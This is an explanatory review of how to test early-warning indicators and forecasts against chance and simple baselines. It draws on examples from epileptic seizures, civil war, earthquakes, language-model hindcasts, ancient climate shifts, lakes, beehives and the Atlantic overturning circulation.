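A warning that is right one time in seven can still be useful. It raises the probability of a shift that year from 2% to 14%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.5%. Such a warning might justify extra monitoring of a lake, though probably not an expensive restoration.

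Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The indicator is correct in 898 of the 1,000 years, or about 90%, while someone who never gives a warning is correct in 980. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning research, and four of these reported that scientists had used unsuitable scores, such as accuracy when the outcome is rare.

### Comparison with random alarms

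A better test compares the indicator with alarms switched on at random for the same share of the time. The geophysicist George Molchan introduced a diagram for this around 1990. It plots the share of events missed on the vertical axis against the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis. An indicator that never gives an alarm is at the top left, and a permanent alarm is at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the diagonal between these corners, because alarms that cover 30% of the time catch 30% of the events on average. A useful indicator lies well below the diagonal. In the example above, the alarms cover 11.4% of the years and miss 20% of the shifts, whereas random alarms with the same coverage would miss 88.6%.

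An indicator beats random alarms only if its hit rate exceeds the share of time it spends under alarm. With few events, chance can produce a large gap between the two. If there are five events and random alarms cover a share t of the time, they catch all five with probability t⁵, which is 0.2% when t is 30% but 8% when t is 60%. Catching all five events is therefore not significant at the 5% level if the alarms cover more than about 55% of the time.

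*Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* compares a forecasting algorithm with a random predictor on 125 seizures in three dogs. The random predictor used the same rules for how long a warning lasts and spent the same total time in warning as the algorithm.

Random alarms are too easy to beat when events come in clusters. Earthquakes tend to follow other earthquakes, so a rule that gives an alarm after every earthquake will beat random alarms without anticipating the first in a series. To correct for this, the analyst can replace the share of time covered by alarms, on the horizontal axis of Molchan's diagram, with the share of events expected during the alarms under a simple reference model.

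### Epileptic seizures

An epileptic seizure is an abrupt change in brain activity that usually ends within minutes, so it is only loosely a regime shift. But one patient can have dozens, and researchers have been trying to predict them since the 1980s. Most use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull.

Around 2000, several teams reported that the EEG changed in recognisable ways before a seizure. Most had used short, selected recordings, as Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues noted in *On the predictability of seizures* (2003). The results weakened under stricter tests, and in *Seizure prediction* (2009), Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues judged the algorithms' performance far too low for clinical use. A 2007 review led by Florian Mormann concluded that it was unclear from the literature whether seizures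 were predictable at all. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that studies with short, interrupted or partial recordings still tended to report higher hit rates and fewer false alarms than studies with larger data sets. They attributed this to testing algorithms on their training data and to a biased choice of seizure-free periods. No entrant beat chance in the 2007 and 2009 contests, which used continuous recordings from three people and a separate test set.

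Researchers also developed a test that uses surrogate seizure times. They leave the EEG and its alarms unchanged and shuffle the intervals between seizures to make many artificial sequences. They then score the alarms against each artificial sequence and against the real seizures. If the real score is not clearly better than the artificial ones, the indicator has shown no predictive power.

This test needs a fair number of events. Four intervals have only 24 possible orders, so even if the real order scores best, the p-value is 1/24, or 4%. With three intervals there are six orders, and the lowest possible p-value is 17%. The test also assumes that a seizure does not affect the indicator, although the EEG often changes afterwards. For this reason, Andrzejak and colleagues proposed keeping the real seizure times and randomising the alarms, while preserving features such as a typical pattern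 of alarms after each seizure. They warn that a significant result on one such test does not prove that the predictor can foresee seizures. Each test assumes that the predictor is useless but also makes other assumptions about how it behaves, and the result can be significant because any one of them is false.

The best evidence from long recordings shows modest success. *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes* (2014) covers 531 days of continuous recordings with 558 seizures. It tuned a method on the first part of each patient's record and tested it on the rest. The method identified a pre-seizure state in 13.2% of patients.

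A later contest, in 2014, used much more data. The winning entry scored 0.84 on the AUC, the ranking score that Kindel used for the civil-war models. Guessing would score 0.5. The winner of a similar contest in 2016 scored 0.81. The two contests had more than 1,200 participants, so Kuhlmann and colleagues caution that some algorithms may have done well by luck. But the 2014 winner's performance fell by only 8% on a much larger data set, which suggests that luck contributed little to its score.

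The strongest evidence comes from a trial described by Kuhlmann and colleagues. Fifteen people received electrodes inside the skull and a hand-held device with warning lights. After a recording period, the investigators built an algorithm for each of nine patients and ran it in real time for four months. The algorithms beat chance in all nine patients and did very well in three, with hit rates of 86%, 100% and 100%.

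The two patients with perfect scores had three seizures each, so the lower bound on each hit rate is only 0.37. One was under a high-risk warning for 31% of the time, and random alarms would have had about a 3% chance of catching all three seizures. The other was under warning for just 3% of the time, so luck is a very unlikely explanation, provided the seizures were independent. In the other six patients, hit rates were between 54% and 71%, and warnings covered 15% to 41% of the time.

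A frozen model can beat random forecasts on new patients but be no better than a very simple rule. *Prospective validation of a seizure diary forecasting falls short* (Goldenholz, Eccleston and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network, unchanged, on 25 new patients after it had done well in an earlier study of old seizure diaries. Its skill was 0.53 relative to its own forecasts in shuffled order, but −0.01 relative to each patient's average over the previous 84 days.

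The shuffling explains most of this contrast. It gave some patients forecasts meant for others, so a model could beat the shuffled forecasts just by identifying who had frequent seizures. When Goldenholz and colleagues shuffled the forecasts only within each patient, the network beat them in just seven of the 25. They also scored the network on the diaries from before the study, in which patients had apparently left out many seizures. On this worse data, it beat both the shuffled forecasts and the average.

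Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, repeated the comparison on 1,101 held-out patients and 36 from prospective studies. None of the five models consistently beat a 90-day average, which they call the Napkin method because a patient could work it out on a napkin. They note that most earlier diary studies compared their models only with chance.

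This makes some favourable results hard to interpret. *Prospective validation of a mobile and wearable app to forecast seizure risk* reports that forecasts from patients' seizure cycles beat chance in 41 of 43 app users, with an average AUC of 0.69, but they may not have beaten a running average. One of the five models Chang and colleagues tested was a cycle model, and it did worse than the running average, although they had merged its hourly forecasts into daily ones, which may have blurred the cycles. *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (2020) reports hindcasts for 14 patients that beat a random predictor, which is encouraging for the theory, but a random predictor is easy to beat.

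A double-blinded trial that began in May 2025 will set a higher standard. According to Syfrah (2025), which lists clinical trials, it will compare forecasts from brain recordings with shuffled forecasts and with the patients' own forecasts. The investigators expect to complete the main part of the trial in April 2028.

### Civil war

Political scientists moved from regressions like those of Collier and Hoeffler to more complex methods, such as random forests, and some reported almost perfect forecasts of civil war. To check these claims, Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature and found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and had published their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, the standard older method for yes-or-no outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four, all of which had appeared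 in leading journals.

Three of the errors involved missing data. National statistics have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on the rest of the data set. If they do this before splitting the data, estimates in the training rows draw on the test rows and vice versa. If the estimates also draw on the outcome, a filled-in income figure can partly reveal whether war broke out. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others misused a data set whose gaps were already filled. The fourth team's predictors included stand-ins for the outcome.

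After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had inflated the scores of the simple models too, but it inflated those of the complex models more. A large advantage for a flexible model on a small data set is therefore a reason to look for leakage. The older models retained whatever skill they had, so the result does not mean that civil wars are unpredictable.

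Even with clean test data, a small number of events leaves a model's accuracy uncertain. Another of the 12 papers, by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model that drew on theories of how conflicts escalate, but the test period contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC, and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives they compared it with. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

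### Earthquakes

A short series of past events provides little support for a forecast. Moderate earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The five intervals between them averaged about 22 years and ranged from 12 to 32. Using these intervals, the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast in 1985 that the next earthquake would come in about 1988. They gave a 95% probability that it would come before 1993, but it did not come until September 2004.

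Earthquake researchers have since built a testing system in which modellers do not score their own forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that began in 2007, has run testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe. Before the test period starts, modellers register a forecast or hand over the code that will produce it, and they cannot adjust anything afterwards. A typical forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each magnitude range for each cell of a map. The centre compares the forecast with an earthquake catalogue chosen in advance.

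One of the scores compares two models, A and B, by their information gain per earthquake:

gain = (1/N) Σ ln(Aᵢ/Bᵢ) − (total A − total B)/N

Here N is the number of earthquakes that occurred, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the numbers the models forecast in the cell where earthquake i struck, and the totals are the numbers they forecast overall. If A has the same total as B but twice B's number in each cell where an earthquake struck, A's gain is ln 2, or 0.69. If B's total is correct and A doubles all of B's numbers, the first term is still 0.69, but the second subtracts 1, so A's gain is −0.31. A modeller therefore cannot improve on a correct total by forecasting more earthquakes everywhere, just as an indicator cannot beat random alarms by staying on all the time.

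The project grew out of a Californian experiment that tested five-year forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. From 2006 to 2010, 31 occurred. The forecast that did best, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, relied mainly on where small earthquakes had struck before. The experiment had so many test cases because it included moderate earthquakes, and earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. An ecologist could similarly score an indicator on partial or short-lived changes in lakes. Both approaches assume that a method that works for small events also works for large ones, and only large events can confirm this.

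### Hindcasts by language models

Researchers also ask large language models to forecast, and hindcasts are an especially poor test of these models because the outcome may be in their training data. Asking one to "predict" the 2008 financial crisis from data up to 2006 would mostly test whether it can answer without using later information from its training. The usual precaution is to ask only about events after the model's stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show that this date does not guarantee that the model has no later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it had no information about later events, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They could not rule out a guess, since people were already discussing such a meeting in October.

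A search tool can also leak the outcome, even when it returns only old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. Those pages may well have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them highly because people had since become interested in them.

The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and tells it that the answer is already known. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. They recommend using only questions for which the researcher could already have verified every possible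 answer.

Even a long list of questions may depend on very few events. A model used in 2023 to forecast American politics in 2025 could base every answer on one candidate winning the 2024 election. It would have about an even chance of an excellent score, but a hundred questions would test it on little more than one event.

The safest cutoff is the model's release date, as long as its developer does not later update the model or its standing instructions. Researchers can then collect enough outcomes for common events in a few months, but they would wait 50 years on average for a single shift with a base rate of 2% a year.

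## Does slowing recovery distinguish systems that shift from those that do not?

The best-known evidence that systems slow down before a regime shift comes from the ancient climate. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) examined the records leading up to eight abrupt shifts, including the ends of four ice ages and the drying of North Africa. In the detrended records, lag-1 autocorrelation rose before all eight. A year later, Scheffer and colleagues argued in a review that the signal was generic, so the same measurement might work for lakes, the climate and financial markets.

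With eight hits out of eight, the 95% lower bound on the hit rate is 0.69. But all eight records led up to a shift, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The 2008 team compared them only with artificial records from a simple stable model.

Most researchers in this field measure a rise in the indicator with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of values in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise scores 1 and no trend scores about 0. The standard significance test for τ assumes that the values are independent, but neighbouring windows share most of their data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that with enough data this test will find a significant trend whether or not a shift is coming. The 2008 team's artificial records are a better standard.

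Some of the eight results depended on the analyst's choices. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012), Lenton, Livina and colleagues, including Dakos and Scheffer, retested three ancient climate records and three model simulations, varying the window length, the method of removing the trend and the spacing of the data. They found robust signs of slowing before the warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago. The signs were less clear before an earlier warming in Greenland and before the end of the last ice age in Antarctica.

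### Shifts that happen by chance

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) objected to testing indicators only on systems that had shifted. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that he is innocent given the evidence. In a Californian trial, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The court convicted a man who matched, although several innocent people might match in a city of millions. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

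In this analogy, the innocent suspect is a stable system hit by an unlikely run of shocks. A stable system is unlikely to collapse in any given period, but a researcher who searches long records for collapses will select the periods in which it did.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population with these rates of birth and death:

births = Kn²/(n² + h²)

deaths = en + a

Here n is the number of animals, and the other letters are constants. When n is small, births fall roughly with the square of n while deaths fall more slowly, so the population dies out below a certain threshold and returns to a stable size above it. Because the constants never changed, the population never approached a bifurcation, and any collapse was due to chance. They report that 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed, although they also mention 20,000 runs.

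They took the 500 readings before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the threshold, and calculated τ for the variance and the autocorrelation. Many of the collapsed runs had much higher values of τ than runs of the same model that did not collapse. A second model, with two stable population sizes, gave the same result.

A population slightly below its stable size tends to recover, so to reach the threshold it must take many downward steps in quick succession. This slide, not slower recovery, raises the autocorrelation because each reading is close to the one before, and raises the variance because the readings are far from the average.

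Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings were not correct, even though the populations did collapse, because most populations in that position recover and a collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the warning. An analyst can tell only in hindsight which slides continued and which did not. Cutting off the last readings does not solve the problem, because she does not know where the slide began, and in a system that really was approaching a bifurcation she would be discarding part of the signal.

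The simulation shows that a rise in the indicator before a known shift is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the rise is real and the analyst has measured it properly. It does not show that the eight ancient climate shifts happened by chance, or that every chance shift will look like slowing recovery. If the slide is short compared with the spacing of the readings or the length of the window, it barely affects the indicator.

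Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each of the 266 runs with a model that includes the speed of approach to a bifurcation. The estimated speed was never distinguishable from zero, so this method produced no false alarms, though they do not claim it is immune to the fallacy. They recommend experiments with replicates, in which the researcher sees every case and not just those chosen because a shift occurred.

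### Missed events and false alarms

In *Quantifying Limits*, the same two researchers measured how many shifts an indicator misses at a given rate of false alarms. They simulated records from their stable and approaching-bifurcation models, then tried to tell the two sets apart using either the trend in variance or a likelihood comparison, which measures how much better the approaching-bifurcation model fits a record than the stable model does.

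They fitted the models to three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that other researchers had driven towards a crash, and one of the Antarctic ice-core records from the 2008 study. The table gives the share of systems approaching a shift that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Record | Readings | Trend in variance | Likelihood comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
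| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On the two real records, the trend in variance did no better than random warnings, which would also detect 5%. To detect 90% of the systems approaching a shift in the ice-core case, it would have given false alarms in 93% of the stable ones. The trend in autocorrelation, the indicator used in the 2008 study, also did little better than chance on the two real records.

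The test conditions favoured the indicators because the simulated systems obeyed the theory, and an analyst cannot be sure that real systems do. The same reservation applies to the 100% for the likelihood comparison, which means that the two fitted models produce records that are easy to tell apart. It does not establish that either model describes how the ice age began or ended.

### Trends that look like slowing

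An indicator can also rise because the analyst has not removed a trend. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple curves of growth and decay, none of which can have a critical transition. They tested each curve with noise of constant size and with noise proportional to the curve's value, which makes 24 cases (22 in their text). The standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose in 11 of these.

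The cause is easy to see in one of their curves, x = (i/N)², where i is the time step and N is 10,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and each window covers 500 steps. At first the curve is nearly flat, so the window contains little but noise, and the autocorrelation is about zero. In the last window the curve climbs by almost 0.1. A steady climb of height c has a standard deviation of c/√12, or about 0.028 here, which brings the total to

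√(0.01² + 0.028²) ≈ 0.03

The standard deviation has tripled. The climb now accounts for about 89% of the variance, and since neighbouring points on it are almost equal, the autocorrelation is also about 0.89. An analyst who saw only the standard deviation and the autocorrelation would think that the system had slowed greatly.

The same reasoning explains all of Jäger and Füllsack's results with constant noise. The seven curves that became steeper each gave a false alarm, and the five that kept the same slope or flattened did not. When they removed the trend, by any of three methods, all 11 false alarms disappeared. In the global temperature record, too, both indicators rose in the raw data but not after they removed the trend.

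Jäger and Füllsack's result is a good reason to distrust studies that do not remove the trend. It barely weakens the 2008 study, which had removed the trends. It also does not show that removing the trend is enough, because all 12 curves were smooth and the noise was uncorrelated over time, so only the trend could mislead. Jäger and Füllsack also do not settle whether removing the trend can erase a genuine warning.

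If the shocks themselves get larger, the variance will rise even in a record with no trend. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, shows that pure noise with a gradually growing amplitude can give a τ close to 1. He proposes testing the shape of the rise. Near a bifurcation, theory predicts that the variance will grow as

V = A/(u_c − u)^γ + B

where u is the changing condition, u_c is its critical value, A and B are constants, and γ is 0.5 or 1 depending on the type of bifurcation. His method gives a warning only if this curve fits much better than a straight line three times in a row as new data come in.

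The method gave a warning in all 100 simulated runs of a system approaching a bifurcation. It also estimates the critical value, but less reliably, and its estimates were far too low in the runs with the earliest warnings. Each run had 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of the changing condition, and few field records have nearly that much data.

### The Greenland warmings

During the last ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly and then cooled again many times, in swings called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. An ice core from northern Greenland shows 17 of these warmings within the past 60,000 years. This is a large sample for abrupt shifts in the ancient climate, and many teams have analysed it.

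Studies disagree about whether the Dansgaard-Oeschger warmings gave any warning. Ditlevsen, Kristensen and Andersen, in *The recurrence time of Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, studied the intervals between 27 events and concluded that random disturbances alone caused them. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen reached a similar view in a 2010 paper subtitled *Early warning and wishful thinking*. They found that the ice core ruled out a gradual approach to a bifurcation, so the warmings would be nearly unpredictable. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, reported weak warning signals when they combined the events. They thought the evidence best fitted a bifurcation with gradually changing conditions.

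These findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Combining many events can reveal a pattern too weak to see in any one of them. But a signal that appears only in the combined data is of little use to a forecaster, who has to judge a single event. The combined data also consist entirely of cold periods that ended in a warming, so inferences from them are also open to the prosecutor's fallacy.

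*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2025) uses the climate's response to volcanic eruptions, which occur at times researchers can identify, instead of inferring the recovery rate from random fluctuations. If the climate was losing stability, its response to eruptions should have changed as the shift approached. Some important measurements from the ice showed slower recovery before the abrupt coolings, but none did before the warmings.

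But the size of the fluctuations, the usual indicator, rose significantly before both the warmings and the coolings across a set of eight measurements. If the volcanic test is right, the fluctuations grew before the warmings for some reason other than slower recovery. An analyst who had only the fluctuations would have counted both cases as successes for the theory.

Even so, the absence of slowing does not prove that the warmings were random. The study mentions that eruptions may have triggered some of them before the climate had fully lost its stability. It also cites evidence that some warmings were predictable well in advance, perhaps because the climate was in a self-sustained cycle. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) describes the conclusions on these events as "deeply divided". More analyses of the same 17 warmings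 are unlikely to settle the matter, because researchers test each new method on events they already know.

### Lakes

A whole-lake experiment provides better evidence for the theory, because the researchers caused the shift themselves and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake for comparison. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years, until its food web changed. Warning signals appeared in the lake with added fish more than a year before the change was complete.

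This design avoids the prosecutor's fallacy because the researchers chose the lake before they knew the outcome. The experiment also shows that the signal can appear in a real ecosystem with weather and seasons. But one shift and one negative case are too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The researchers also found the signals when they reanalysed the data, knowing that a shift had happened, and they had pushed the lake slowly in one direction, as the theory requires.

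Results were much worse for ordinary lakes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long plankton records from lakes in several parts of the world. They classified how each lake had changed, then checked whether the indicators had signalled the change in advance. They found few critical transitions, and plant and animal plankton in the same lake often changed in different ways. Most indicators did no better than chance. Those that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, but the results depended heavily on how the team processed the data.

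The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Carpenter and colleagues tested whether a lake recovers more slowly when someone pushes it towards a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether slowing recovery helps to predict abrupt changes in lakes generally, which is usually what a lake manager needs to know. Many of those changes may not involve a threshold.

### Beehives

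Poor results in the field can have several causes. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) separate them by asking whether the system can have the kind of shift that slowing down precedes, whether the available measurements are good enough to detect the slowing, and whether detecting it helps predict which systems will shift.

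They began with the health of a single bee. The known influences on it, such as parasites and immunity, reinforce one another in ways that could produce an abrupt collapse. A warning signal could therefore exist, but no one could monitor it, because reliably measuring a bee's health kills the bee.

They analysed three published models of whole colonies. In each, the colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, and at a critical death rate it can no longer sustain itself. The colony's size falls to zero continuously, without the sudden drop that ecologists usually have in mind, but recovery still slows near the critical point, so the answer to the first question is yes, at least in the models.

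To answer the second question, they simulated one of the models at ten death rates, from safe to nearly critical, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they took readings. They needed about 1,600 days of data at each rate to find one. No real colony would keep a constant death rate for over four years, let alone do so ten times.

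For the third question, they used temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Bees keep a healthy hive close to 35°C in summer, so its temperature is a rough sign of the colony's condition. The beekeepers had treated five of the hives against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the five untreated ones collapsed.

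The team calculated each indicator using only data up to the current date, as a beekeeper would have to. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in colonies that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in colonies that survived. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
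| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Lowest daily temperature | – | 0.48 |

Falling mean temperature was the best indicator in both data sets. Using it requires no theory of critical slowing down, and a beekeeper could track it with a thermometer. The lowest daily temperature, which an earlier study had recommended, was no better than guessing here.

With only ten hives, though, none of these scores means much. If each hive counts once, a worthless indicator has about a 95% chance of scoring between 0.12 and 0.88. The mean temperature's advantage and the variance's poor score could both easily be luck. Proverbio and colleagues warn that the numbers are exploratory. The hives provide no evidence that slowing down predicts collapse, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

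Warnings based on mean temperature did little to distinguish the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. Proverbio and colleagues chose the warning threshold that best separated the two groups in these same data, which should have made the rule look better than it would on new data. Even so, with the daily averages, it gave a lasting warning in only two of the four colonies that collapsed but in all six that survived. With the 20-minute readings, it gave one in all ten. They suggest that the warnings came later in healthy hives, but by 23 September the rule had already given one in four of the six survivors, compared with three of the four that collapsed.

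Part of the problem is that every colony becomes weaker and cooler towards winter, and most hives showed a marked change in temperature around mid-October whether or not they were dying. Temperature is also a poor guide to the number of bees, since some hives stayed warm while their population fell. And the fluctuations in temperature were strongly autocorrelated from the start, which makes any further rise hard to see.

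All the treated hives stood in one place and all the untreated hives in another, 4 km away, and every colony that collapsed had the mites. Even an indicator that separated the two groups perfectly might therefore have been detecting mites or some difference between the sites. Proverbio and colleagues call for experiments that vary infestation and colony strength independently.

### Classifiers trained on simulations

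In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury, Sujith and colleagues tried to get more out of the same data by training a neural network on simulated systems, some of which were approaching bifurcations of various kinds. The network learned patterns that many systems share near a bifurcation, so in principle it can work on systems outside its training data. They tested it on 268 simulated and real records from ecology, climate science, epidemiology and the study of heat-driven vibrations. It detected more of the approaching shifts than variance and autocorrelation did, with fewer false alarms, and could often identify the type of bifurcation.

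*Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to systems that change in discrete steps, such as a heartbeat. The new network also outperformed the standard indicators, both in simulations and on clusters of chick heart cells that switched to an alternating rhythm. The heart-cell data are a real out-of-sample test, but they are close to an ideal case because the type of bifurcation is known and there are many beats to learn from.

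The plankton records were a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues tested a neural network that Smita Deb, one of the team, had helped to develop, and it performed poorly. This does not show that the network of Bury and colleagues, which is a different one, would also fail. But both networks learned from simulated systems, and a network trained to recognise approaching bifurcations can detect little in lakes where bifurcations seldom occur.

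*Deep learning for tipping points: preprocessing matters*, a comment by Fabian Dablander and Thomas Bury, the lead developer of the 2021 network, shows that the network's output also depends on seemingly unimportant details of how the analyst prepares the data. Proverbio and colleagues did not test any machine learning on the hives, but they expect that a network trained on standard assumptions about noise would struggle there because hive temperatures violate those assumptions.

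### When the signals have skill

Whether slowing down gives a useful warning depends largely on how fast conditions change. An analyst needs a long window to estimate the recovery rate, and if the system's stability changes a lot within one window, the estimate is an average of conditions that no longer apply. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, measured this effect in a simple model:

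dΦ/dt = (1/ε)(Φ − Φ³/3 − μ) + noise

Φ is the state of the system and μ is the condition that changes. The stable state disappears when μ reaches 2/3. ε is the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change, so when ε is small, the system responds quickly enough to settle as conditions change.

They ran 5,000 simulations with μ rising to 0.6, just short of the threshold, and 5,000 in which it stayed at zero. They scored how well a significant rise in variance or autocorrelation separated the two groups. The indicators had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, so the system had to respond at least ten times as fast as conditions were changing. Even that limit required the best window length, which they found by trying many. With a poorly chosen window, the limit on ε could fall below 0.01.

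Most large parts of the climate do not meet this condition under present warming. Clarke and colleagues assumed that conditions change over 50 years, and estimated ε at roughly 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. These estimates are crude, but none is below 0.1. Ancient shifts that followed slow changes in the Earth's orbit were a much easier case, so an indicator's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on shifts caused by rapid warming.

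Measurements across space could help. If a forest has many patches that hardly affect one another, an analyst can compare them at a single moment instead of over a long window. In the simulations, the variance between patches retained some skill up to an ε of about 1. It also gave fewer false alarms than the variance over time when the system was moving away from the threshold. The method fails when the patches are so closely linked that they fluctuate together, as in an ocean current.

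Clarke and colleagues name forests as a promising application, but they estimate that the Amazon is at or beyond the limit of ε ≈ 1. The model also assumes that all patches are alike and experience the same change in conditions. Rainfall and soil vary across a real forest, so the analyst would first have to remove those differences.

An accurate estimate of the recovery rate is not enough to forecast a shift. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, point out that the forecaster must also assume the rate will keep declining. They list four requirements for a skilful warning: conditions must change slowly compared with the system, the noise must be small, the analyst must be able to estimate the system's stability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the trend in stability must last long enough to reach the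 threshold. A good fit to the past trend does not guarantee the last requirement, because conditions may level off or reverse.

The trend can also accelerate. If a slow system influences a faster one and the slow system tips, conditions for the faster system change much more quickly than before. In simulations by Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, an analyst watching the faster system typically got a warning only once the slow system had begun to tip. The lead time depended on how long the slow system took to tip, regardless of how many years of gradual change had come before.

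## How can warnings of an Atlantic circulation collapse be tested when none has been observed?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north through the Atlantic. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Salt also makes the water denser, so if the circulation weakens and brings less salt north, the water there sinks less readily and the circulation weakens further. Because of this feedback, the AMOC may have two stable states, the present one and a collapsed one. A collapse would change temperatures, rainfall and sea level, especially in north-western Europe. Nobody has observed one, and instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* describes the decline in that record as marginally significant,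 and the record as too short to separate a trend from natural variation.

### A date from sea temperatures

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the AMOC would collapse. They needed a longer record than direct measurements provide, so they used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that should cool relative to other seas when the AMOC weakens. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average. The variance and autocorrelation of this proxy have been above their early levels since about 1970.

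To get from this warning to a date, they assumed that the AMOC follows the simplest equation with a bifurcation:

dX/dt = p − A(X − m)² + noise

X is the proxy, A and m are constants, and p measures how far conditions are from the threshold. While p is positive, X has a stable state at m + √(p/A) and returns to it at a rate of 2√(Ap). When p reaches zero, the stable state disappears. The square of the recovery rate is 4Ap, so it falls in a straight line if p does. An analyst can therefore estimate the recovery rate from the fluctuations, plot its square against time, and extend the line to zero.

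Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that p was constant until 1924 and has since fallen in a straight line, which reaches zero in 2057. They also used maximum likelihood, which finds the constants that make the whole record most probable. This gave an estimate of 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

The interval for the collapse date was 2034–2128 in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint and 2025–2095 in the journal. Their *Author Correction* (2025) then fixed a coding error that had moved the estimate by eight years. The choice of proxy matters much more. When they subtracted the global average once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123 and the interval to 2075–2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because that best matched other estimates of the circulation for 1957–2004.

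### Why the date is so uncertain

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the maximum-likelihood method on 10,000 simulated records of a system that cannot tip. The records had a downward trend and shocks that became more correlated over time. The method gave a collapse date for every record. Its equation always contains a threshold, so the method cannot detect that a system has none.

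Missing data also affect the predicted date of collapse. Early measurements of sea temperature covered only parts of the ocean, and the compilers of each data set fill the gaps differently. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used HadISST, in which the filled values stay close to the average where there are few measurements. This dampens the early fluctuations, so the variance rises as coverage improves, even if the ocean has not changed. Of the data sets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST showed variance rising over the whole period.

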